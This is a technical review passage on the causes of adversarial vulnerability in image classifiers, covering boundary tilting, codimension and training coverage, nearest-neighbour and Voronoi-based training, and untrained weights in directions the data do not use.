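Even a clear result from such a test does not show that on-manifold and off-manifold vulnerability have separate causes. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies widely, so it counts as an on-manifold feature, while the presence of a beak varies little and counts as off-manifold. Most birds have longer wings than insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so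 the classifier also needs the beak. Gradient descent learns low-variance features slowly, and if training stops early, the decision boundary lies too close to the data in the off-manifold direction. Haldar and colleagues prove this difference in learning speed for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. An attacker would find the weakness off the manifold, but it arises because the classes overlap in wing length, an on-manifold feature, and the classifier therefore has to rely on the beak.

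## How can a decision boundary lie close to the data without causing test errors?

Images occupy only a small part of pixel space, but a decision boundary runs through all of it. If the boundary crosses the data manifold at a shallow angle, it can separate the classes perfectly and still pass close to nearly every image. Tanay and Griffin proposed this in 2016 as the cause of adversarial examples and called it boundary tilting.

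### A tilted line in the plane

Suppose an image has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Every image of class A is at (1, 0) and every image of class B is at (−1, 0), so x₂ never varies. A linear classifier with weights (1, t) computes the score x₁ + t·x₂ and answers A when the score is positive. The second term is zero for every image in the data, so the test error is zero whatever the value of t. But the distance from either class to the boundary is

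$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}} .$$

| Weight t on the unused number | Tilt of the boundary | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.10 |
| 100 | 89.4° | 0.01 |

At t = 10, the shortest path from (1, 0) to the boundary ends at about (0.99, −0.10). Almost all of this movement is in x₂, the direction normal to the data. An attacker restricted to the horizontal axis would still need to move a distance of 1.

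In two dimensions, random noise would soon push some data points across a nearby decision boundary. In thousands of dimensions it rarely does, because only a very small part of a random change is in the direction of the boundary. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) models classifiers that resist random noise but not adversarial attacks, and lists boundary tilting among the mechanisms that could explain part of this paradox.

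### Measuring the tilt

To measure tilt in general, Tanay and Griffin use mirror images. Let c be a linear classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let d(x) be the signed distance from x to the boundary. The mirror image of x is

$$m(x) = x - 2\,d(x)\,c .$$

A point's mirror image across the decision boundary is the nearest point with exactly the opposite score. With t = 0, the mirror image of (1, 0) is (−1, 0), a real member of class B, so the classifier's change of answer is correct. With t = 10, the mirror image is (0.98, −0.20), which is still practically a member of class A.

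By their strict definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples only if the mirror images of each class are exactly the other class. Real classes are unlikely to meet this condition, so they use the nearest-centroid classifier as a reference. It averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its boundary therefore mirrors one average, i, onto the other, j. For any other linear classifier, they define the adversarial strength as

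$$s = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\|j-m(i)\|}{\|i-m(i)\|}\right).$$

The strength is large when the mirror image of i stays close to i and far from j. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, the strength equals the deviation angle, δ, between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. In the example with t = 10, the two distances are 1.99 and 0.199, so the strength is 84.3°, which equals the tilt in the table.

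The deviation angle also determines how far the data are from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that for classes of equal size the average distance is

$$\tfrac12\,\|j-i\|\cos\delta ,$$

where misclassified images count as negative distances. The average distance shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 90°.

### How many labels a tilt changes

Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting a boundary usually changes some labels. Tanay and Griffin calculate the share for data that form a normal distribution centred on the boundary. Let v_z be the variance in the direction of the tilt and v_⊥ the variance in the direction at right angles to it, which an untilted classifier would use. Increasing the tilt from θ₁ to θ₂ changes this share of labels:

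$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

To see why, we can stretch the plane until the cloud of data is round. The two boundaries remain straight lines, and the two arctangents give their new angles. In a round cloud, the share of points between two lines through the centre is the angle between them divided by π.

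In their example, the variance ratio is one in a million and the tilt increases from 9° to 81°. After stretching, these angles become about 0.01° and 0.36°, so only 0.2% of labels change. But the distance from a typical image to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of what it was.

If the variance in the tilt direction is exactly zero, no tilt below 90° changes any label. With a small but positive variance, a tilt close enough to 90° does change labels. In the same example, a tilt of 89.9° would change about 17% of them.

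Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) confirmed the effect in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*. They deliberately tilted the decision boundary of a network trained to recognize house numbers. Its test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median length of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

### Useful and useless tilt

The nearest-centroid classifier is usually not the most accurate linear classifier, so some tilt can reduce test error. Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples into three types by how far the classifier tilts:

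- Type 0 examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier, which has no tilt.
- Type 1 examples affect classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate linear classifier. Tilt in this range can improve accuracy.
- Type 2 examples affect classifiers that tilt further than the most accurate one. The extra tilt is useless, because a less tilted classifier would be at least as accurate.

The angle alone does not show whether a tilt is useful. In the earlier example with an obvious shape and a faint texture, the most accurate classifier has a deviation angle of 88°. All of that tilt is useful, even though it makes the classifier easy to attack. The nearest-centroid classifier, which relies almost entirely on the shape, makes thousands of times as many errors.

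### Overfitting as a cause of tilt

Tanay and Griffin suggest that useless tilt comes from overfitting. A few noisy or mislabelled training images lie on the wrong side of a sensible boundary, and tilting the boundary in a direction where the data hardly vary can often put them on the side that matches their labels.

L2 regularization (weight decay), the usual form of regularization, discourages overfitting by penalizing long weight vectors. The length of the weight vector w has no direct effect on the boundary, since w and 2w classify every image the same way, but it multiplies every score and so affects the loss. When w is long, most correctly classified images have a loss near zero, so training mostly responds to the few misclassified images. When w is short, every image contributes to the loss, and training increases the average distance to the boundary, which pulls w towards the weight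 vector of the nearest-centroid classifier.

They demonstrated this with artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise in both classes, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the classes, separated them perfectly. It had no adversarial examples, because reflecting an image across the decision boundary turned a black half white.

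They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which makes an error rate of at least 2.5% unavoidable on new data. With regularization, the SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of about 3°. Without regularization, it fitted every training image, including the noise, but the angle rose to about 87° and barely visible, noise-like perturbations could make it misclassify images.

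The same happened when an SVM had to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. A setting called C determines how heavily training penalizes images that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, so a smaller C means stronger regularization. Tanay and Griffin tried seven values, from 0.00001 to 10:

- At the smallest C, the deviation angle was about 4°, and the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7.
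- As C rose to 0.01, the boundary tilted mainly in directions where the digits vary a lot, and test error fell to its minimum. This tilt was useful.
- From C = 0.1 upwards, training error approached zero but test error rose. The boundary tilted in low-variance directions, and the angle reached about 83°.

The SVM's boundary never tilted in the roughly 145 directions in which the digits do not vary, because such a tilt cannot help fit any training image. Overfitting therefore doesn't explain sensitivity in such directions. A network trained by gradient descent might still have some sensitivity there because of its random starting weights.

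Regularization also stopped working when they rescaled the data first. After they gave every pixel the same variance, the SVM's test error improved slightly, to 1.2%, but its deviation angle was about 86°. Rescaling the principal axes instead gave a test error of 1.5% and an angle of almost exactly 90°, partly because rounding errors had created tiny variances that the rescaling magnified. A perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool this classifier, and random noise of similar size could also do so.

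Tanay and Griffin count these as type 2 examples. But the rescaled classifiers were also slightly more accurate, so some of their tilt may have been useful. We can't be certain which type the examples are without knowing the most accurate linear classifier, and we don't know it for real images.

### The case against linearity and dimension

Tanay and Griffin used the half-black, half-white images as one argument against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. The classifier was linear and the images had 10,000 pixels, yet there were no adversarial examples, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to cause them.

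They also enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which increases the dimension about fiftyfold, and added a little random noise to the images at both sizes. An SVM had a test error of 2.7% at either size. Fooling it on 99% of test images took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was equally visible at the two sizes.

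Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, reached a different conclusion for neural networks. Developers usually start a network with random weights of typical size 1/√d. In the score w·x, the positive and negative terms then largely cancel, so the score stays about the same size as d grows. The attacker's changes do not cancel, so by Goodfellow's formula their total effect is about

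$$\varepsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

Going from 32 to 224 pixels a side would therefore make the attack about seven times as strong. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this scaling for untrained networks with common architectures. In their experiments, it persisted after ordinary and adversarial training but disappeared under strong regularization.

Tanay and Griffin argued that the score grows as fast as the attacker's change to it. That holds when the weights form a smooth pattern that matches the images, as in their regularized SVM, but not when the weights are random.

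In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of regularization on enlarged MNIST digits. They also tested batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. The table gives a small network's accuracy under attack, with the same perturbation budget per pixel at each image size.

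| Pixels a side | Neither technique | Batch normalization | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | not reported |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% |

Larger images made the network more vulnerable when it was trained without weight decay. With weight decay, accuracy under attack was the same at both enlarged sizes, but clean accuracy fell by about 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points. Galloway and colleagues conclude that input dimension has no inherent link to vulnerability.

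These results are consistent with each other if dimension matters mainly for poorly regularized classifiers. However, enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding detail, so the experiments provide little evidence about photographs that contain more detail at higher resolution.

### Does tilt explain deep networks?

Well-regularized linear classifiers on MNIST fail only under visible changes, which often look like parts of the other digit. Overfitted ones fail under faint, noise-like changes, as deep networks do. Because of this resemblance, Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that adversarial examples for deep networks come from a curved version of useless tilt. Their mathematics covers only flat boundaries. It shows that a boundary can tilt without affecting test error, but not that training a deep network produces such a boundary.

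Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, trained a two-layer network to separate two clouds of points in the plane, and the learned boundary tilted in the low-variance direction. They conjecture that adversarial training removes this tilt.

If overfitting were the main cause in deep networks, stronger regularization should make them much more robust. It does help in small models. Tanay and Griffin (2018) trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.1. The stronger decay lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and attacks needed larger, more recognizable changes. They also observed that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

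*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) found the same pattern. For a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues had reported a 99% error rate under attack at ε = 0.25. Weight decay, with starting weights set to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, reduced this to 59%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. Some of the remaining errors may be excusable, since many of the attacked digits were ambiguous even to people. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, weight decay usually raised accuracy under attack by only 3 to 6 percentage points for budgets below 16/255 and did not help at larger ones.

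The benefit of weight decay is also modest for networks that already use adversarial training. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), removing weight decay lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 percentage points.

Weight decay may just be the wrong regularizer for deep networks. It worked on the SVM only when applied to raw pixels, and a deep network transforms its input many times. But more training data should also reduce overfitting, and in the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, the extra data lowered test error while pixel attacks remained about as successful.

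Other evidence suggests that much of the tilt in deep networks is useful. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for the directions in pixel space in which a network's decision boundary curves most, and moved images along them. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a mild diamond pattern caused almost any image to be classified as a frog. Jetley and colleagues found that networks also use these directions to classify ordinary images, so making a network ignore them reduces its accuracy, which would not happen if the tilt were useless.

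The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues support the same conclusion. The "bugs" that Crawford and colleagues found are closer to useless tilt, but they were very rare among successful attacks on an ordinary network at the usual perturbation budget.

More recent theory also covers curved boundaries. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) considers a classifier's excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest achievable. Excess error under attack is comparable to ordinary excess error plus a separate term for the boundary's susceptibility to attack. Reducing this susceptibility can raise ordinary error, much as removing a useful tilt would. It is not yet known whether this susceptibility helps explain why neural networks are so sensitive in particular directions.

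## Does a large gap between data dimension and input dimension cause vulnerability?

Boundary tilting needs directions in which the data hardly vary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the number of directions leaving the manifold, the codimension d − k, is itself a key source of adversarial examples. The training data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, but a robust classifier must also correctly classify the points around it in the d-dimensional input space.

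### The tube and the decision axis

In this model, each class has its own manifold, and every training image lies exactly on one of these manifolds. A robust classifier has to correctly label the whole epsilon-tube around each class manifold.

Whether a robust classifier exists depends on how far apart the classes are. The decision axis is the set of points whose nearest points on the data manifold belong to two or more classes. Its reach is the shortest distance from the data to the axis. For two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, the decision axis is the circle with radius 2, and the reach is 1. If the perturbation budget is smaller than the reach, the tubes of that radius around different classes don't meet, and a classifier with the decision axis as its boundary makes no errors in them. Such a classifier exists at any codimension, but learning it from samples is difficult.

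### How much of the tube the training data cover

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as an ideal learner that gives the correct label everywhere within a ball of fixed radius around each training point and may give any label outside the balls. They then ask what share of the tube n such balls can cover when the balls and the tube both have radius ε.

Let V_d be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The n balls have a total volume of at most nV_dε^d. To measure the tube, place a (d − k)-dimensional ball at each point of the manifold, pointing in the normal directions. This gives a volume of V_{d−k}ε^{d−k} times the manifold's own k-dimensional volume, vol(M), which is exact for a flat manifold apart from its edges. Dividing the two gives

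$$\text{share covered}\;\le\;\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{n\,\varepsilon^{k}}{\mathrm{vol}(M)} .$$

The first factor shrinks roughly as (2π/(d − k))^{k/2}, so for a fixed manifold and training set, the share approaches zero as the codimension grows.

The bound is easy to work out for a flat plane (k = 2), where V_d/V_{d−2} is 2π/d. If the training points form a square grid with a spacing of √2·ε, the widest at which the balls still cover the plane, each point accounts for an area of 2ε². Then nε²/vol(M) is ½ and the bound is π/d.

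| Ambient dimension d | Largest share of the tube covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.40% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.10% |

The same balls completely cover the plane itself at every d. For a flat 20-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, with the same kind of grid, the bound is about 1 part in 10^20.

The balls around the training points cover such a small share of the tube because most of a high-dimensional tube's volume is near its outer surface, almost ε above the manifold. A ball reaches that height only directly above its centre. In 100 dimensions, if a spot on the plane is 0.3ε from the nearest training point, that point's ball contains only about 1% of the part of the tube above the spot.

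Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also calculate how many balls it would take to cover the tube. A grid of 225 balls of radius 1 covers a square plane with sides of length 20 in any number of dimensions. Covering the tube around that plane takes at least 6,366 balls in 100 dimensions and about 196,000 in 3,072. In general, this lower bound grows as (d − k)^{k/2}.

These results depend heavily on giving the balls the same radius as the tube. A point at height ε above a spot on the plane that is δ from a training point is √(ε² + δ²) from that training point, whatever d is. If the balls have radius 1 and the tube has radius 0.9, the balls cover the tube as long as every spot on the plane is within 0.43 of a training point. The number of training points needed for this is the same in 3,072 dimensions as in three.

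### Why nearest neighbours need fewer points

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. A training point's Voronoi cell is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. When the training points are dense, the cells are long in the normal directions, so they extend into the parts of the tube that the balls do not cover.

Suppose every point on the manifold is within δ of a training point, and the reach is r. A point in the tube is then at most ε + δ from a training point of its own class, and at least 2r − ε from every other class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore correct throughout the tube if δ < 2(r − ε). The ideal ball-based learner, with balls of radius r, requires δ ≤ r − ε, which is half the nearest-neighbour bound.

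These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct a case in which a similar gap is unavoidable. The classes are two parallel, flat k-dimensional squares, 2 apart, which makes the reach 1. Nearest neighbours now need δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε), and the ball-based learner needs δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). The number of points needed to cover a k-dimensional set grows as 1/δ^k, so the ball-based learner needs more training points by a factor of about

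$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}}\right)^{k}\;\ge\;2^{k/2}.$$

For k = 20, this is a factor of at least 1,024. The formula doesn't contain d, so the advantage of nearest neighbours in this case depends only on the intrinsic dimension and the budget, even though the result is part of an argument about codimension.

### Spheres, norms and network size

Two further theorems concern concentric spheres, which have a codimension of 1. One shows that no boundary is best against every kind of attack, because the decision axis for the ℓ∞ norm differs from the one for the ℓ2 norm. If the spheres have radii of 1 and 3, the ℓ2 axis is 1 away from the inner sphere. By the formula in the proof, the ℓ∞ axis comes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.26 of that sphere in 100 dimensions, and 0.05 in 3,072. This may explain why an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept only 35% accuracy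 under ℓ2 attacks. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell think the network did what it was trained to do, whereas others had blamed overfitting.

The other theorem concerns how large a network must be to be robust. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces. To separate circles with radii 1 and 3, a boundary needs at least three straight segments. To also withstand perturbations of size up to 0.5, it needs at least four, rising to eight at 0.9 and 23 at 0.99. For spheres, the number of linear regions needed grows exponentially with d when the perturbation budget is close enough to the reach.

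A sphere's intrinsic dimension rises with the input dimension d, so the theorem doesn't separate the effects of the two. For data on a k-dimensional manifold, *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a network of size exponential in k, rather than d, can reach zero robust test error.

### Experiments on circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell varied codimension alone by adding coordinates that are zero for every data point. In one dataset, the two classes are circles with radii 1 and 3, each with 1,000 random training points. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units and attacked them with the fast gradient method and with BIM, a version that takes many small steps. With both training algorithms they used, average accuracy under attack fell steadily as the codimension rose. This is the most direct evidence for their argument, because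 the circles and the amount of data stayed the same.

They also measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal directions. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share expected for random directions, which was calculated for this report.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of normal | Random directions within 10° of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
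| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks clearly favour normal directions at low codimension. At a codimension of 500, they are normal slightly less often than random noise would be, so their angles are not evidence of a preference either way.

The second dataset consists of two parallel planes, 2 apart, with 450 training points in total. The networks were adversarially trained with a budget of 1. As the codimension rose, BIM found errors at smaller and smaller budgets, while a nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors at any budget. The setup probably favours the nearest-neighbour classifier. If the grids of training points on the two planes line up, as the description suggests, its boundary runs exactly halfway between the planes, which is the best possible position.

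Raising the number of training points to 6,498 helped the networks at low codimension but made little difference at high codimension. This is hard to reconcile with the volume argument. With that many training points, every location on the planes is within 0.25 of one of them, so the ideal ball-based learner would withstand perturbations of size up to about 0.97 at any codimension. Many of the remaining errors were therefore probably inside the balls, where adversarial training should have removed them.

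An experiment on a two-dimensional version of the planes suggests how that can happen. After training against PGD, the network had gradients of almost zero near the data, and PGD made little progress there. The network was robust to PGD but less robust to the fast gradient method and BIM, whose steps don't depend on the size of the gradient. Adversarial training doesn't correct errors that its attack fails to find.

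### Handwritten digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with Mądry's robust network on MNIST, testing both on BIM examples made against the network. The two did about equally well up to a per-pixel perturbation budget of 0.3, the budget used to train the network. At 0.5, the network's accuracy was 0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier's was 78%.

This favours nearest neighbours, because the attacker had targeted the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled that classifier but not the network. Many of the altered digits had begun to look like the wrong class, though. The network was 91% confident that one of them was a 0, but most people would call it an 8.

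Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, made such comparisons more reliable by computing the smallest successful perturbation exactly. For each training point of another class, they find the smallest perturbation that brings the input closer to that point than to any training point of the correct class, and then take the smallest of these. Earlier attacks had been far from optimal, but even under the exact attack, nearest neighbour classifiers had a lower robust error than a convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

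None of these tests varied the codimension. Enlarging MNIST digits raises it, but this made networks more vulnerable only when they were trained without weight decay.

### Training in Voronoi cells

If balls are the wrong shape, adversarial training could use another one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, let the attacker move anywhere inside the training point's Voronoi cell:

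$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in \mathrm{Vor}(x)} L(f(x';w),\,y)\Big].$$

Restricting the attack to a cell requires no perturbation budget, because the cell is small where another class is near and large elsewhere. Checking every training point would be slow, so the attack checks only the ten nearest points in each other class. It takes steps that increase the loss and stops when the next step would bring the image closer to one of these points than to its starting point.

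They scored each network by its average accuracy over a range of attack budgets, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Training in balls | Training in Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|
| Planes, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Planes, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On the planes, Voronoi cells helped by the same amount at codimension 10 and codimension 500. Both methods lost 0.07 between the two, so changing the shape did not remove the effect of codimension.

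The gain on MNIST comes mostly from budgets above 0.3, which the older network was not trained on. At a budget of 0.4, the older network kept 2.6% accuracy and the new one kept 76.3%. Retraining with balls of radius 0.4 raised the older method's score to 0.76, which closes most of the gap. On CIFAR-10, the new network was more accurate at large budgets but less accurate on clean images. All these scores come from the fast gradient method and BIM, so stronger attacks might lower them.

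Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020) prove in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* that, apart from ties on the borders between cells, the nearest-neighbour classifier is the only one that is correct throughout every training point's cell. If this kind of training fully met the Voronoi goal, the network would therefore make the same predictions as the nearest-neighbour classifier, including its mistakes on new data. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, which may be why the method at best tied on CIFAR-10.

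### Uncovered points need not be errors

The volume bound shows how much of the tube lies outside the training balls, but a classifier can still be correct there. The ideal learner may behave arbitrarily outside the balls, whereas a real network extrapolates. On the parallel planes, a maximum-margin linear classifier can find the perfect boundary from two training points, one directly above the other. The balls around these points cover almost none of the tube, yet the classifier is correct everywhere in it, at any codimension.

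Nearest-neighbour classifiers also stay robust at high codimension if the data are dense enough. This guarantee is of little use for photographs, because the number of images needed to reach that density grows exponentially with k.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) starts, as Stutz and colleagues do, from a network whose loss is constant along the manifold, in this case zero. Any gradient at a data point is then normal to the manifold, so a gradient-based attack would have nothing to follow if there were no normal directions. A codimension of at least 1 is therefore necessary for this kind of vulnerability, but not sufficient.

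They also prove that the data do not constrain the normal gradient. For any normal vector v at a data point, one infinitely wide network fits the data perfectly with gradient v there, and another does so with gradient −v. High codimension gives a network more directions in which it can be sensitive, but training determines whether it becomes sensitive in them.

The sensitivity can cancel out in Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks, weighted by how well each explains the data. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, the average normal gradient is exactly zero if the manifold is a flat subspace, however many normal directions there are. The proof requires the exact weighting, which nobody can compute for realistic networks. A gradient of zero at the data also doesn't rule out errors farther away.

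High codimension isn't necessary for adversarial examples in general, either. The concentric spheres studied by Gilmer's group have a codimension of only 1, yet networks misclassified points on them. The zero-loss assumption excludes such on-manifold errors.

### When low-dimensional data help

Several theorems suggest that low-dimensional data can make robustness easier. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) considers data in a flat subspace and attacks bounded in ℓ2 norm. A decision boundary that meets the subspace at a slant puts more of the data within the attacker's reach than one that meets it at a right angle. The search for the best robust classifier can therefore ignore the unused dimensions, and adding more of them doesn't lower the best achievable robustness. For ℓ∞ attacks, the proof covers only subspaces aligned with the coordinate axes.

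*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) studies two standard statistical models and finds that the lowest achievable error under attack approaches the lowest achievable ordinary error as the data become more structured. A particular classifier can still be accurate but fragile, even when another classifier is both accurate and robust.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* also shows, without assuming a manifold, that a robust classifier exists if nearly all of each class falls in its own region and little of it falls within 2ε of another class's region. The classifier can be built by labeling everything within ε of each region with that region's class and resolving the few overlaps. Like the decision axis, this construction shows that a solution exists but doesn't provide a way to learn it.

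### The dimension of a network's own classes

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the dimension that matters is that of the region of pixel space a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, not that of the data or the input. To sample the region for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network classifies the image as a cat with that confidence.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, while photographs of one class spread over about 10. The sampled region is so extensive that almost any image is close to it. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust networks.

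All 18 networks classify the same photographs at the same resolution, so the codimension is the same for all of them. But their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to over 70%. Codimension therefore can't explain why one network is more robust than another.

It is less clear that the dimension of the region causes vulnerability. An ordinary network classifies noise as a cat after only a tiny change, so the samples stay close to the noise they started from, which spreads evenly over all 3,072 dimensions. A robust network needs a much larger change, which moves the samples away from the noise. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily small changes alter the network's output, rather than being a separate cause of that weakness.

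## What does training do in the directions the data do not use?

One explanation for a network's sensitivity in normal directions is that training never changes its weights there, so they keep their random starting values.

### Weights that never move

Take a linear classifier with score w·x. After each training image x, gradient descent changes w by −αL′x, where α is the step size and L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score. Let v be a direction at right angles to every training image, so that v·x = 0. Then

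$$v\cdot w_{\text{new}} \;=\; v\cdot w_{\text{old}}-\alpha L'\,(v\cdot x)\;=\;v\cdot w_{\text{old}} .$$

Every update is a multiple of a training image, so the part of w along v never changes. This part has no effect on the score of any image in the data, so it affects neither training error nor test error. But an attacker who moves an image along v changes the score by v·w for each unit of distance. The same argument applies to the first layer of a deeper network, because the update to each hidden unit's weights is also a multiple of the input.

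Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out the consequences for a network with m hidden units,

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(w_i\cdot x,\,0),$$

whose answer is the sign of N(x). A unit is active when w_i·x is positive. They make three main assumptions:

- The data lie exactly in a flat k-dimensional subspace through the origin.
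- The starting weights in the first layer are random, with variance 1/d, which is a standard choice.
- Gradient descent trains only the first layer, without weight decay. The output weights u_i stay at +1/√m or −1/√m.

They assume nothing about how many training points there are or how those points are arranged within the subspace.

The normal part of the gradient at a data point is a sum of random vectors, one for each active unit. With a active units, its typical length is √(a(d − k)/(md)). Melamed and colleagues prove that it is almost always at least

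$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,(d-k)}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

If half the units are active and nearly all directions are normal, the typical length is about 0.7 and the guaranteed minimum is about 0.5.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because units can switch on or off as the input moves. A second theorem therefore constructs one. The attacker takes the normal part of each unit's weights, adds it if the unit pushes against the current answer, and subtracts it if the unit supports that answer. In high codimension, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so each unit responds mainly to its own term. The perturbation changes the network's answer, and its length is at most

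$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{a'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{d-k}},$$

where a′ is the number of active units that push towards the other answer. The direction is the same for every input that receives the same answer. It also leads away from the real data of both classes, so a change in the true label can't excuse the error.

The perturbation is small relative to the input if the score N(x) is small. Training tends to keep the score small for the points nearest the decision boundary, because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the score rises. At a score of 10, the slope is only about 0.00005, so training has almost stopped. The input's length, by contrast, grows as √d if its coordinates have a fixed typical size.

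The second theorem is of little use for networks of realistic size. It requires a codimension of at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units at the dimension of CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues call this a technical limitation of the proof. The constant in the theorem's bound is also large. If a quarter of the units count towards a′, the bound is about 45 times the score, while all-black and all-white CIFAR-10 images are only 55 apart. A rough estimate from the gradient is only about 1.4 times the score.

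### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover starting weights cause the weakness, making them smaller should reduce it. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by ten divides the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data by ten.

Weight decay has the same effect more gradually. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and in the normal directions the data contribute no gradient to offset the shrinkage. With step size α and decay strength λ, the leftover weights after T steps are (1 − αλ)^T times their starting values. For α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 61% after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. Weight decay can therefore leave much of these weights in place if training is too short.

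Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal axes. As they reduced the first layer's starting weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks restricted to directions normal to the data subspace both needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace needed about the same. They found a similar result for random points on a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because one change to training reduced off-manifold vulnerability and left on-manifold vulnerability almost unchanged.

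But the experimenters made their data lie exactly in a flat subspace, and real images only come close to one. In CIFAR-10, 216 principal axes account for 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%. If the manifold is also curved, a direction that is normal to it at one image may be tangent to it at another, so the second image can train the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

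### What remains after very long training

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the effect of the starting weights would disappear if training ran to convergence. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing in the directions that the data use. The starting weights in the other directions stay the same size and become a negligible share of the total. In the limit, each unit's weight vector is a combination of training images and so lies within their subspace.

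Convergence in this sense is very slow. In a linear model, the score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the score takes about the square of the number of steps. Haldar's group accepts that starting weights matter in practice, where training is finite, but looks for a cause that would remain even if training continued indefinitely.

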